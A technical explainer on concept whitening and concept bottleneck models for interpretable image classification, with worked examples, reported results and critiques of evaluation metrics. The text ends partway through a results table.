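Removing the correlations between a layer's units does not fix the directions of its axes, because the units can still be rotated. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) use labelled example images to choose the rotation. Their method replaces the batch normalisation in one layer. It makes the units uncorrelated, then rotates them so that, for example, images of airplanes lie along axis 1 and images of beds along axis 2. The examples can come from a separate collection, so a network trained to recognise scenes can be aligned using photographs of single objects, without anyone labelling the objects in the scenes.

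### Why concept directions overlap

One way to find a concept in a trained network is to average the network's activations on example images of the concept and take the vector from the origin to that average. But the vectors for two unrelated concepts may point in almost the same direction.

This can happen when all the activations lie far from the origin. Suppose a layer has two units, and the average activations are (10, 10) for all images, (11, 10) for airplanes and (10, 11) for beds. The cosine between the airplane and bed vectors is 0.995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Subtracting the overall average moves these vectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Batch normalisation already does this subtraction and also rescales each unit to a variance of 1.

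But it doesn't remove correlations. When the activations of two units tend to rise and fall together, plotting them against each other gives a long, thin cloud. Concepts towards the same end of that cloud have vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have little else in common.

### Whitening

Whitening turns the long cloud into a round one. It multiplies the centred activations by a matrix W:

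z = W(x − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here x holds the activations, μ their averages and Σ their covariance matrix, with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. After this step, every unit has a variance of 1 and no two units are correlated.

For two units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, one such matrix is

```
Σ =  1     0.8          W =   1.491   -0.745
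     0.8   1                 -0.745    1.491
```

The new first unit is 1.491 times the old first unit minus 0.745 times the old second unit, which removes the correlation between the two. If the images of concept A average (1, 0.6) and those of concept B average (0.6, 1), the cosine between these averages is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88. Whitening moves them to (1.04, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.04), which lowers the cosine to 0.28 and widens the angle from 28 to 74 degrees.

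The angle is still not 90 degrees, because W depends on how the units vary across all images, not on where these two concepts lie. Making the units uncorrelated therefore doesn't guarantee orthogonal concepts, although the same matrix would have made these two orthogonal if their averages had been (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

W is also only one of infinitely many matrices that whiten these units, because any rotation of a whitened layer is also whitened (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015, *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*). The W above, known as ZCA whitening, keeps the new units as close as possible to the old ones. Concept whitening uses the freedom to choose a rotation to line the axes up with the labelled concepts. The impossibility proof of Locatello and colleagues relies on the same freedom.

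### Choosing the rotation

The designer assigns each concept to an axis. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the directions of the new axes, the method looks for the directions that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · z over the example images of concept j)

while all axes stay at right angles to one another. Each concept's examples should therefore have large values on their own axis.

In the two-unit example, suppose the designer assigns concept A to axis 2 and concept B to axis 1. Before rotation, each concept averages 0.15 on its assigned axis, for a total of 0.30. The best solution swaps the axes, which raises the total to 2.09. Strictly, a swap is a reflection, which the right-angle condition also allows. The cosine between the concepts stays at 0.28, since no rotation changes angles. Images of A still average a seventh as much on B's axis as on their own.

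A convolutional layer has a list of activations at every position in the image. The method treats each position as a separate data point when whitening the layer, and applies the same rotation to all of them. But the objective uses a single number per image and concept, so Chen and colleagues keep the highest value in each small patch of a feature map, then average those values. They also tried simpler summaries, but the plain maximum did badly in an early layer and the plain average did badly in a late one.

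### Training in turns

Training alternates between two tasks. For 20 batches of ordinary training images, it holds the rotation fixed and adjusts the rest of the network to reduce the classification error. The network calculates μ and W afresh for each batch and keeps running averages for later use on new images. Then it processes a batch of examples for each concept and updates only the rotation matrix Q, whose columns are the axes:

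Q ← (I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient, which shows how to turn each axis towards its concept's examples, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Adding the gradient to Q would stop the axes from being at right angles. This formula, the Cayley transform, keeps them at right angles because the product of the two brackets is always a rotation.

The concept labels directly train only the rotation, so an axis for airplanes or beds can only pick out features that the lower layers learn for classification. The layers above have to adapt to the new axes, especially where a ReLU follows the rotation.

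Rotating a layer of a pretrained network to match labelled concepts takes one more epoch of training. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the method outside image recognition, to a network that classifies crystals.

### Accuracy and separation

Chen and colleagues whitened one layer at a time in networks trained to recognise scenes in Places365. They took their concepts from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, and cropped out each object to use as an example. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over different layers and over five runs with three randomly chosen concepts each.

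| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

All four networks stayed within one percentage point of the original networks' accuracy. The small gains may come from the extra epoch of training, which the original networks apparently didn't get. Raising the number of concepts in ResNet-18 from three to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

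Chen and colleagues tested whether whitening separated the concepts by comparing images of seven kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-18. They divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the average between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. It was 0.85 in a network with ordinary batch normalisation and an auxiliary loss that trained one unit to recognise each concept. Training units to classify concepts therefore did little to separate the concepts in the layer as a whole.

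Before the division, the average cosine between different concepts was 0.05 with whitening and about 0.74 in both other networks. This drop overstates how much better whitening separates concepts, because in a layer of 512 uncorrelated units with equal variance, almost any two images are nearly orthogonal, whatever they show. A cosine of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.35 imply that even images of the same concept had a cosine of only about 0.14. The ratio is the fairer measure because it allows for this.

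### How well the axes rank images

Chen and colleagues also calculated each axis's AUC for telling its concept from other objects. The axes did much better in late layers than in early ones:

| Concept | 2nd layer | 16th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

The whitened axes were compared with the best single filter of an ordinary network and with two post-hoc methods, TCAV and IBD, which fit a linear classifier for each concept to a trained network's activations. The comparison covered 14 concepts and eight layers. The charts show the whitened axes ahead in most cases, but the paper gives no numbers for the other methods.

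The comparison favoured concept whitening because the classifiers for TCAV and IBD were trained to tell crops of an object from random scenes, but tested on telling them from crops of the other 79 objects. The whitened axes had been fitted to seven kinds of crop at once, so they had already had to separate some of these objects. Each concept was also rare in the test set, which makes a high AUC weaker evidence. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) reports that whitened units were at least as impure as those of methods trained without concept labels, on a stricter measure of what else a unit encodes.

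### What the early axes pick up

The method assigns an airplane axis even to the network's second layer, which can't recognise an airplane. To find out what that axis detects, Chen and colleagues looked at the ten images with the highest values on it. Most showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The bed axis responded most to warm colours, and the person axis to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light.

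By the 12th layer, the axis for "horse" responded to parts of images that looked like horses' legs, and the one for "person" mainly to hands and faces. By the 16th, the horse axis responded to the animal's body. Some axes responded to other things when the scenes contained no good examples of the object. The top images for "umbrella" included tents, and those for "bench" included slats and wooden textures.

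The team also followed single images through the network, whitening a different layer each time. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, but lower in later ones. A sunset ranked high on the bed axis in early layers because of its warm colours, then rose on the airplane axis in later layers.

These descriptions depend on how the method summarises a feature map. With a plain average instead of the usual summary, the person axis in the second layer responded most to dense textures. With the maximum, the bed axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours. So at least some of the simple characteristics that Chen and colleagues say the network "discovered" in complex concepts reflect the choice of summary. Ten images per axis is also little evidence of what an axis detects.

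### Whether the network uses the axes

An axis could match its concept perfectly without affecting any prediction. To test this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the values of one axis among the test images and divided the loss after shuffling by the loss before. This ratio is the concept's importance. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.6, the importance is 1.5. An importance of 1 means that the network performs equally well without the information on that axis.

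The airplane axis mattered for recognising airfields, and the scores for "bed" and "bedroom" and for "book" and "library" were also well above 1. Unrelated pairs, such as "airplane" and "bedroom", scored close to 1. So the network uses these axes to recognise related scenes. But Rudin and colleagues' strict definition of disentanglement also requires that no other unit carry information about airplanes, which shuffling one axis can't establish. In the two-unit example, an image of A also activates B's axis.

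Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 9,058 images of skin lesions to predict whether a lesion was malignant. They chose two concepts that were labelled in the data set, patient age under 20 and lesion size of at least 10 millimetres. Balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without it.

The age axis had an importance of about 1, so the network hardly used it. The size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no label. In the ten images that activated it most, it seemed to respond to lesion borders, and irregular borders are a well-known warning sign of melanoma. In slides about the work, Chen and colleagues note that doctors also rank the border above size and size above age.

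This reading is plausible, but it again rests on ten images. To confirm it, a physician would have to label irregular borders and someone would have to train an axis on those labels. Until then, 510 of the study's 512 axes have no name, including the one that matters most to the diagnosis.

### Concepts that occur together

Airplanes usually appear with sky, and Chen and colleagues concede that forcing their axes to be uncorrelated may be too strict. The matrix W from the two-unit example shows why. Suppose that the two units are already perfect detectors, one for airplanes and one for sky. Each concept appears in half of the images, and the units are correlated at 0.8 only because the concepts are. A unit is then +1 when its concept is present and −1 when it isn't. Whitening turns the airplane unit into 1.491 × airplane − 0.745 × sky, which takes these values:

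| | Sky | No sky |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| No airplane | −2.24 | −0.75 |

The new unit responds three times as strongly to an airplane in a hangar as to one in the sky. It still has a perfect AUC, because every image with an airplane scores higher than every image without one. But its value now also shows whether the image contains sky, whereas the original unit's value only gave evidence of it. Kessy and colleagues proved that this W keeps the new units as close to the old ones as whitening allows, so a different rotation wouldn't help. Whitening makes the units uncorrelated, even though two perfect detectors would be as correlated as their concepts.

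An axis may also make the opposite error, responding to something that often appears with the concept as if it were the concept. The sunset that rose on the airplane axis is an example, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use skies to detect airplanes. A crop of an airplane in flight contains sky, so the examples link the two.

Correlated concepts also cause problems for other concept-based methods. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that in a collection of celebrity photographs, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because both are common in pictures of men. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) used artificial images of three-dimensional shapes and found that a model may learn only one of two highly correlated concepts and use it to predict the other.

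Whitening gives some protection against relying on spurious features, which only accompany the right answer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers fitted to a network's activations. These classifiers favour features with a large variance, even spurious ones, and whitening removes that preference by giving all directions the same variance.

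It doesn't remove the reliance entirely. The theorem covers a genuine feature, such as an airplane, and a companion, such as sky, that agrees with the label in a fixed share of the training examples. If that share is 90% and the noise in both features is a tenth the size of the signal, the formula gives the genuine feature a weight of 0.97 and the companion 0.02, once both are on the same scale. If the noise is as large as the signal, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24, because sky still helps predict the label when the airplane is hard to detect.

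### Groups of related axes

Chen and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a looser form of whitening. The designer would sort concepts into general topics and give each topic several axes. Only axes in the same topic could be correlated, so the covariance matrix of the whitened layer would be block-diagonal instead of the identity matrix. For example, "airplane" and "sky" could share a block and keep their natural correlation.

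Two later methods group related concepts, but both still require uncorrelated axes. In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) arrange concepts in a tree, where "apple" might be the parent of the varieties Melrose, Fuji and Golden. An image of a parent concept should have high values on both the parent's axis and its children's axes, so the objective adds the average value on the children's axes to the value on the parent's axis. Another loss keeps images of sibling concepts a minimum distance apart, but closer to one another than to images of cousin concepts. The rotation changes every 30 batches.

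The team tested hierarchical concept whitening on 9,173 farming photographs in 21 classes. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 69.49%, compared with 69.25% for plain concept whitening. Both figures varied by more than three points between runs, so there is no real difference. The team didn't report the accuracy of a network without whitening. Plots of individual images give stronger evidence. On the axes for Melrose and Fuji apples, plain concept whitening put nearly all images in the same corner, while the hierarchical version spread them out in a way much closer to what was intended. In the fourth layer, the top five images on the plain method's Melrose axis were all weeds.

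These plots suggest that the plain method handles related concepts poorly. But the hierarchical version still requires all axes to be uncorrelated, while perfect detectors for "Melrose" and "apple" would be correlated because every Melrose is an apple. Dai and colleagues did not measure how well each axis detected its concept.

*Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, by Barton, Le and colleagues, addresses the many axes that have no label. The method reserves a group of axes for each general concept, such as "beak". Some axes in the group have labels of their own, such as "hooked beak", and others are free. If an image has only the general label, the objective counts only the axis in the group that responds most, so a free axis can specialise in a kind of beak that nobody labelled.

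In one test, the team labelled birds with black, green, red and white napes, and included birds with blue napes but left them unlabelled. As intended, the free axis picked out birds with a consistent colouring that none of the labelled axes covered. But the axis for green napes also retrieved birds in front of green leaves.

On photographs of birds with 36 detailed concepts, the axes had an average AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.670 for plain concept whitening in the same layer. On objects from COCO, the advantage largely disappeared in late layers, presumably because animals, food and sports equipment are easy to tell apart anyway. Accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points and never by more than five.

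The figure of 0.822 warrants some caution. Barton and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.616 in another comparison that also uses all other concepts as negative examples, for a ResNet-18 with the same concepts and the same whitened layer. They don't explain the difference. The AUC rose from 0.616 to 0.865 when they compared each concept only with others in its own group, such as one kind of beak with other kinds.

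### Several concepts in one image

Chen and colleagues could crop their examples because people had drawn boxes around the objects in COCO. Medical images rarely come with such boxes, and one skin lesion may show several relevant features at once. In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) replace the boxes with masks that can be produced from image-level labels alone.

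The method first trains a separate network to recognise the concepts. It uses this network's weights to score how much each position in the image counts towards each concept, scales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the positions above 0.5. The rotation step then averages the activations over those positions only, so that the axis for "irregular streaks" depends on the area with streaks and not on the rest of the lesion.

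Hou and colleagues tested this on the data sets Derm7pt (827 images, 12 concepts) and SkinCon (3,230 images, 22 concepts). The table shows the AUC for the diagnosis, in percent.

| Method | Derm7pt | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 89.48 | 80.85 |
| Concept whitening | 86.50 | 79.49 |
| With attention masks | 88.60 | 80.47 |

Plain concept whitening lowered performance by three points on Derm7pt, so the claim that it doesn't hurt performance does not hold everywhere. The masks recovered most of the loss and also improved the concept axes, whose average AUC reached 77.4% on Derm7pt and 78.1% on SkinCon. On Derm7pt, the average AUC was 74.8% without masks and 75.9% with random masks, so over 40% of the gain did not depend on finding the right area.

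Masks help when concepts occupy different parts of the image, but they can't separate concepts that cover the same area. The axes must also still be uncorrelated. Hou and colleagues leave relaxing that requirement to future work.

### Correcting for companions by regression

*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) criticizes concept whitening most directly. It argues that an airplane axis also captures sky because concept whitening fits each axis to the average of a concept's examples. Its alternative method estimates what each concept contributes when the others stay the same.

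Suppose an airplane adds (1, 0) to the activations and sky adds (0, 1). Sky appears in 90% of the images with airplanes and in 30% of those without. The average activations of the two groups then differ by (1, 0.6), which includes much of sky's contribution as well as the airplane's. Regressing the activations on both labels at once recovers (1, 0) for the airplane. *ConceptBasis* does this for 256 concepts together, using ridge regression, which gives more stable results when labels are rare or correlated.

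Directions estimated in this way can still overlap, so Zhou and Gerych also train the representation to push them apart. Their method lowered the typical cosine between two concept directions to 0.057, compared with 0.124 for similar training on directions from simple averages. They also added the directions for ten properties of an image and used the sum to search for that image among 278. The correct image was among the top five results 72.8% of the time, up from 62.0%.

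Zhou and Gerych took a network without the extra training and replaced its directions with the nearest orthogonal set. This raised the search's success rate from 57.5% to 65.7%, only about half of the gain from training the representation itself. Concept whitening similarly leaves the lower layers unchanged when it fits its axes to the concepts.

None of these experiments tested concept whitening, though. Zhou and Gerych trained small networks on top of a frozen model of images and text, and compared their method with unwhitened averages. Whitening already subtracts part of what correlated units share. Zhou and Gerych's method might not fix the airplane axis either, because a regression can correct only for labelled concepts. A language model supplied the labels and was told to judge only the main object and ignore the background, so sky behind an airplane would have no label.

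Separating the concepts also lowered the average AUC for predicting a concept from its own direction, from 0.907 with simple averages to 0.868 with *ConceptBasis*. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because an average can draw on anything that tends to accompany a concept. For the same reason, an airplane axis that also responds to sky may have a higher AUC than one that responds only to airplanes.

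## Forcing every prediction through labelled concept units

Concept whitening leaves most of a layer's axes unlabelled, and the network can still rely on them. A concept bottleneck consists of one unit per labelled concept, and the final prediction can use only those units. The idea predates deep learning's success with images, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn almost any modern network into a bottleneck model and how people can then use it.

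### Two predictors in a row

In this model, a concept predictor g turns the image x into k numbers, one per concept, and a label predictor f turns those numbers into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues build it by resizing a late layer of an ordinary network to k units and adding a training loss that pushes each unit towards the label of its concept. The model needs concept labels only during training.

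The label predictor can be a single linear layer, which makes its reasoning easy to follow. Suppose a model has to tell two cuckoos apart using three concepts, with these weights:

| | Black bill | White belly | Reddish wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-billed cuckoo | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Yellow-billed cuckoo | −2 | 1 | 2 |

For a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo in poor light, the concept predictor outputs 0.1 for the bill, 0.9 for the belly and 0.3 for the wings. The black-billed cuckoo scores 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.8 and the yellow-billed one −0.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.3, so the model wrongly picks the yellow-billed cuckoo, giving it a probability of 62%. A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is black changes the bill's value from 0.1 to 1. The scores become 2.6 and −0.5, and the model now gives the right species a probability of 96%. This correction is called an intervention.

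Interventions are the main reason to accept such a strict design. If a second route from the image to the answer bypassed the concepts, it could still carry information about the bill, and correcting the bill unit might change little. Koh and colleagues therefore leave out such side channels, although these would help when the concept list is incomplete.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and separately trains the label predictor on the true concept values. At test time, the label predictor receives predicted values, which it was not trained on. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training the concept predictor first and then training the label predictor on its outputs, so the label predictor can give less weight to poorly predicted concepts.

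Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

Loss = E(label) + λ · Σⱼ E(concept j)

where E is the prediction error and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. The second value looks tiny, but the sum has 112 terms, so the average concept error still counts 1.12 times as much as the label error.

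### Knees and birds

The medical task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places. The other was to identify 200 species in the CUB bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives errors on new images. The X-ray columns show root-mean-square errors, measured in grades for the task and in standard deviations for the concepts.

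| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species (%) | Bird concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the jointly trained model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the error rates of the other two methods were over six points higher. A standard network without the narrow layer had an error rate of 17.3%, almost the same as the standard network with it, so the narrow layer did not cause the extra errors.

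The standard network has no concept units, so Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the concepts from its activations. These classifiers made nearly three times as many errors on bird attributes as the bottleneck units did. A network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task had the lowest species error, 16.2%, but correcting its concept outputs would have no effect because its species prediction doesn't depend on them.

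Both data sets make the bottleneck look somewhat better than it is. Radiologists had recorded eight of the ten X-ray concepts only for patients who at some point had definite arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting the missing values to zero, so the concept labels partly encode the grade they are supposed to explain.

Crowdworkers had described the same bird species inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes marked in most photographs of that species. A network can therefore get the attributes right by recognising the species and outputting that species' attributes, without detecting the wing or the beak, so a concept error of 3% doesn't show that it detects those parts.

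### What corrections achieve

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the labelled ones. On X-rays, correcting two concepts, chosen in advance for their usefulness, reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) report that the error drops to 0.16 when a label predictor trained on true concept values receives the true values of all ten concepts.

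How much a correction helps depends on the training method. The independent model gained the most when all its concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 on the X-rays did slightly worse when given the true values. Its units had stopped matching their concepts closely, so its label predictor had learned to use values with a different meaning from the true ones. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one also made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

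When groups of attributes, such as all the possible wing colours, were corrected in random order, errors on birds also fell, but only after several groups had been corrected. In the joint and sequential models, the label predictor takes raw scores as input instead of probabilities, so no score naturally means "definitely present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error rate without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed on raw scores.

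Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these bird results are optimistic. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and it supplies the standard description of the bird's species for every visible part. Each correction therefore gives information about the species that a person looking only at the photograph might not be able to provide.

### When people make the corrections

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with users. In one, 342 people each sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species. The model used six concepts, including "striped chest", and classified eight of the ten photographs correctly. The team chose images in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

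People working alone were right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 79% for people who saw the model's answer, 82% for those who also saw its concepts, and 83% for those who could change the concepts and watch the answer update. The last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than those who saw only the answer.

Users changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones, so they mostly intervened in the right places. About a third of users never changed anything. The rest reached 86%, significantly more than the group that saw only the answer, but they may have been more motivated.

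The other study asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails using concepts such as "time pressure". Accuracy rose from 76% without help to 81% with the model's answer and 83% with concepts, whether or not users could change them. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. This fits both results, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

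### Maps of what a unit responds to

Correcting a unit's value doesn't change the concept predictor, so a "yellow legs" unit that actually responds to yellow bodies will make the same mistake on the next photograph.

Koh and colleagues found an early sign of this problem when they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against one kind of background during training, and they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48% and 50%. The bottleneck models relied less on the background, presumably because species that share an attribute had appeared against different backgrounds. But their concept error was about 7%, twice the rate on the original photographs, so the concept units were probably using the background too.

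Margeloiu and colleagues used attribution maps to look for the evidence behind single concepts. These maps score each pixel by its influence on a unit. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the unit's output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Integrated gradients add up these effects as a starting picture, here random noise, gradually changes into the image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

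The team applied the maps to training photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three kinds of map highlighted the leg. Independent and joint training gave similar maps, so the problem isn't confined to joint training. The team published only a handful of examples and no score over many images, so it is unclear how common the mismatch is.

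The maps are also open to doubt, as Margeloiu and colleagues point out. Suppose a "yellow legs" unit adds 1 for yellow legs and 1 for a yellow body, but its output can't exceed 1. On a bird with both, the gradient is zero everywhere, because the sum is 2 and a slight change to the image leaves it above the limit. Integrated gradients, starting from a blank image, give the legs and the body half the credit each. Covering the legs leaves the output at 1. All three results are correct, but only covering the legs shows that the unit can output 1 without them. A map can suggest that a unit depends on the wrong part of an image, and changing the image can test this.

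### Covering parts of the image

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They began with artificial images that had a square or a triangle at each of several fixed positions. The shapes were independent, so knowing the left-hand shape did not help predict the right-hand one.

Their harshest test keeps the pixels around one shape fixed and changes the rest of the image to move the value of that shape's unit as far as possible. Concept values run from 0 to 1, and the average movement was at least 0.4 in every network they tried. It exceeded 0.9 in seven-layer networks, even though these networks classified every shape correctly. In convolutional networks, the movement was larger when there were more layers, even with the same number of weights.

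This test is so strict that failing it is weak evidence by itself, because deliberately designed changes can cause errors in most networks. The result shows only that distant pixels *can* control the unit. Covering a shape is closer to what happens in real images, and the seven-layer network passed that test. Its units changed by 0.50 on average when their own shape was covered and by only 0.05 when another shape was.

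The same comparison gave very different results on bird photographs. Raman and colleagues blacked out the pixels around one part of the bird, out to 30% of the image's width, except those closer to another part. Covering the relevant part changed a concept's value by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In everyday photographs from COCO, where the concepts were whole objects, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095 respectively. Filling the covered area with average colours instead of black made little difference for the birds.

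Hiding an unrelated part had almost the same effect as hiding the relevant one, which is a problem. The low figure for the relevant part is not a problem by itself, because the average includes all the attributes a bird lacks, and hiding its tail shouldn't make the network predict that the tail is red. Raman and colleagues also found that networks still predicted the colour of a hidden tail with confidence, probably because they inferred it from the rest of the body.

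When concepts are correlated, a model can provably predict one concept from others without using the part of the image it describes. Suppose four other attributes are clues to the tail's colour. Each occurs in half of the images, independently of the others, and, when present, predicts the colour with 95% certainty. Some predictor is then guaranteed to name the tail's colour from these clues alone with an error of at most 0.05 + 0.5⁴, or about 11%. The concept loss doesn't penalise that predictor for ignoring the tail.

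More varied training data should make the shortcut less reliable. Raman and colleagues compared images that agreed on one concept but differed in others, and measured how far apart the values of that concept's unit could be. The gap shrank as they trained on more of the available combinations of concepts. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday objects. But when every bird of a species has the same labels, 200 species can provide at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes, so many attributes remain hard to separate.

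### Training a unit on the right region

Ordinary concept labels record that a bird has yellow legs, but not where the legs are. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, add marked regions during training to show where each concept appears. Their model produces a map of evidence for each concept, and the unit's value is the average of that map. One loss makes the features inside the marked region match the filter for the right concept. Another rewards positive evidence inside the region and penalises it outside. A third rewards a drop in the unit's value when the region is blurred and scrambled. It also discourages any change in that value when a similar-sized region elsewhere is blurred and scrambled instead.

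Yan and colleagues compared the model with twelve earlier bottleneck methods on six data sets. All of them used CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, so the results don't apply directly to convolutional networks. For each concept in an image, the team drew a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak of an attribution map and counted a hit if the window touched the marked region. This is a generous test, because the window covers about a sixth of the image. The table gives the percentage of hits on bird parts (CUB), parts of everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) and faces (CelebA).

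| Model | Birds | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential bottleneck | 56.2 | 52.0 | 85.9 |
| Joint bottleneck | 53.1 | 45.1 | 86.4 |
| New model without region losses | 17.8 | 39.9 | 64.8 |
| New model | 98.4 | 83.2 | 99.9 |

The new model predicted concepts and classes about as well without the region losses as with them. On birds, its average precision for concepts was 32.8% without them and 32.0% with them, but its hit rate differed by 80 points. A concept's accuracy is therefore almost no guide to whether its unit depends on the right part of the image. Marking regions is laborious, but with marks on just 5% of the training images, the model beat all twelve earlier methods on every data set.

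The hit rate is biased towards the new model, however, because the model's attribution map is essentially the positive part of the evidence map that the losses shaped. As a more independent check, Yan and colleagues removed the region from the image, using a different procedure from the one used in training. The unit's value fell by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the data set, while removing other regions lowered it by at most 0.21. When they trained without the third loss, the fall was only 0.10 to 0.84, although the hit rates barely changed. So a map can peak in the right place while the unit depends only weakly on what is there, and this was still true of the full model on at least one data set.

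### Labels from other models

Few data sets include concept labels, let alone marked image regions. Since 2023, most new bottleneck methods have taken their labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together.

In the label-free concept bottleneck, a typical method, a language model lists visual features for each class, such as "a long tail". CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches each training image. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer's outputs. A later method, VLG-CBM, instead uses Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, and treats a box as evidence that the concept is present.

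*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones. The table shows precision (the share of a model's positive labels that were right), then recall (the share of actual positives that it found), both averaged over concepts. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images.

| Labeller | Birds | Faces | Artificial 3D shapes |
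|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO matched the human labels closely on birds, but none of the three did well on faces. The poor results on artificial shapes are surprising, since the concepts were simple shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that these images look too different from the photographs the models learned from. They left out larger models, which might do better but cost more to run. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

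Concept units trained on automatic labels can also respond to the wrong evidence. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the hit rate on birds was 34.3% for the label-free bottleneck and 22.4% for VLG-CBM, both well below the sequential and joint bottlenecks, which learned from human labels. But two other methods that used human labels scored only about 36%. On faces, the label-free bottleneck had the highest score of the twelve earlier methods, 91.3%, and VLG-CBM had the lowest, 17.5%. Raman and colleagues found that covering the relevant part of a bird changed a label-free concept's value by 0.053, compared with 0.052 for covering an unrelated part.

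### Errors that class accuracy hides

Wrong concept labels often do little harm to the final prediction. In the study by Debole and colleagues, CLIP's labels were mostly wrong, yet a label-free bottleneck recognised its target among the artificial shapes almost as well as one trained on human labels. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.96 and 0.99 respectively.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how large this gap can get. They used artificial images, each showing one object whose known shape, colour and texture together determine its class. They trained concept units on labels from several sources, then predicted the class both with a label predictor trained on those units and with the true rule that links concepts to classes. All figures are percentages.

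| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
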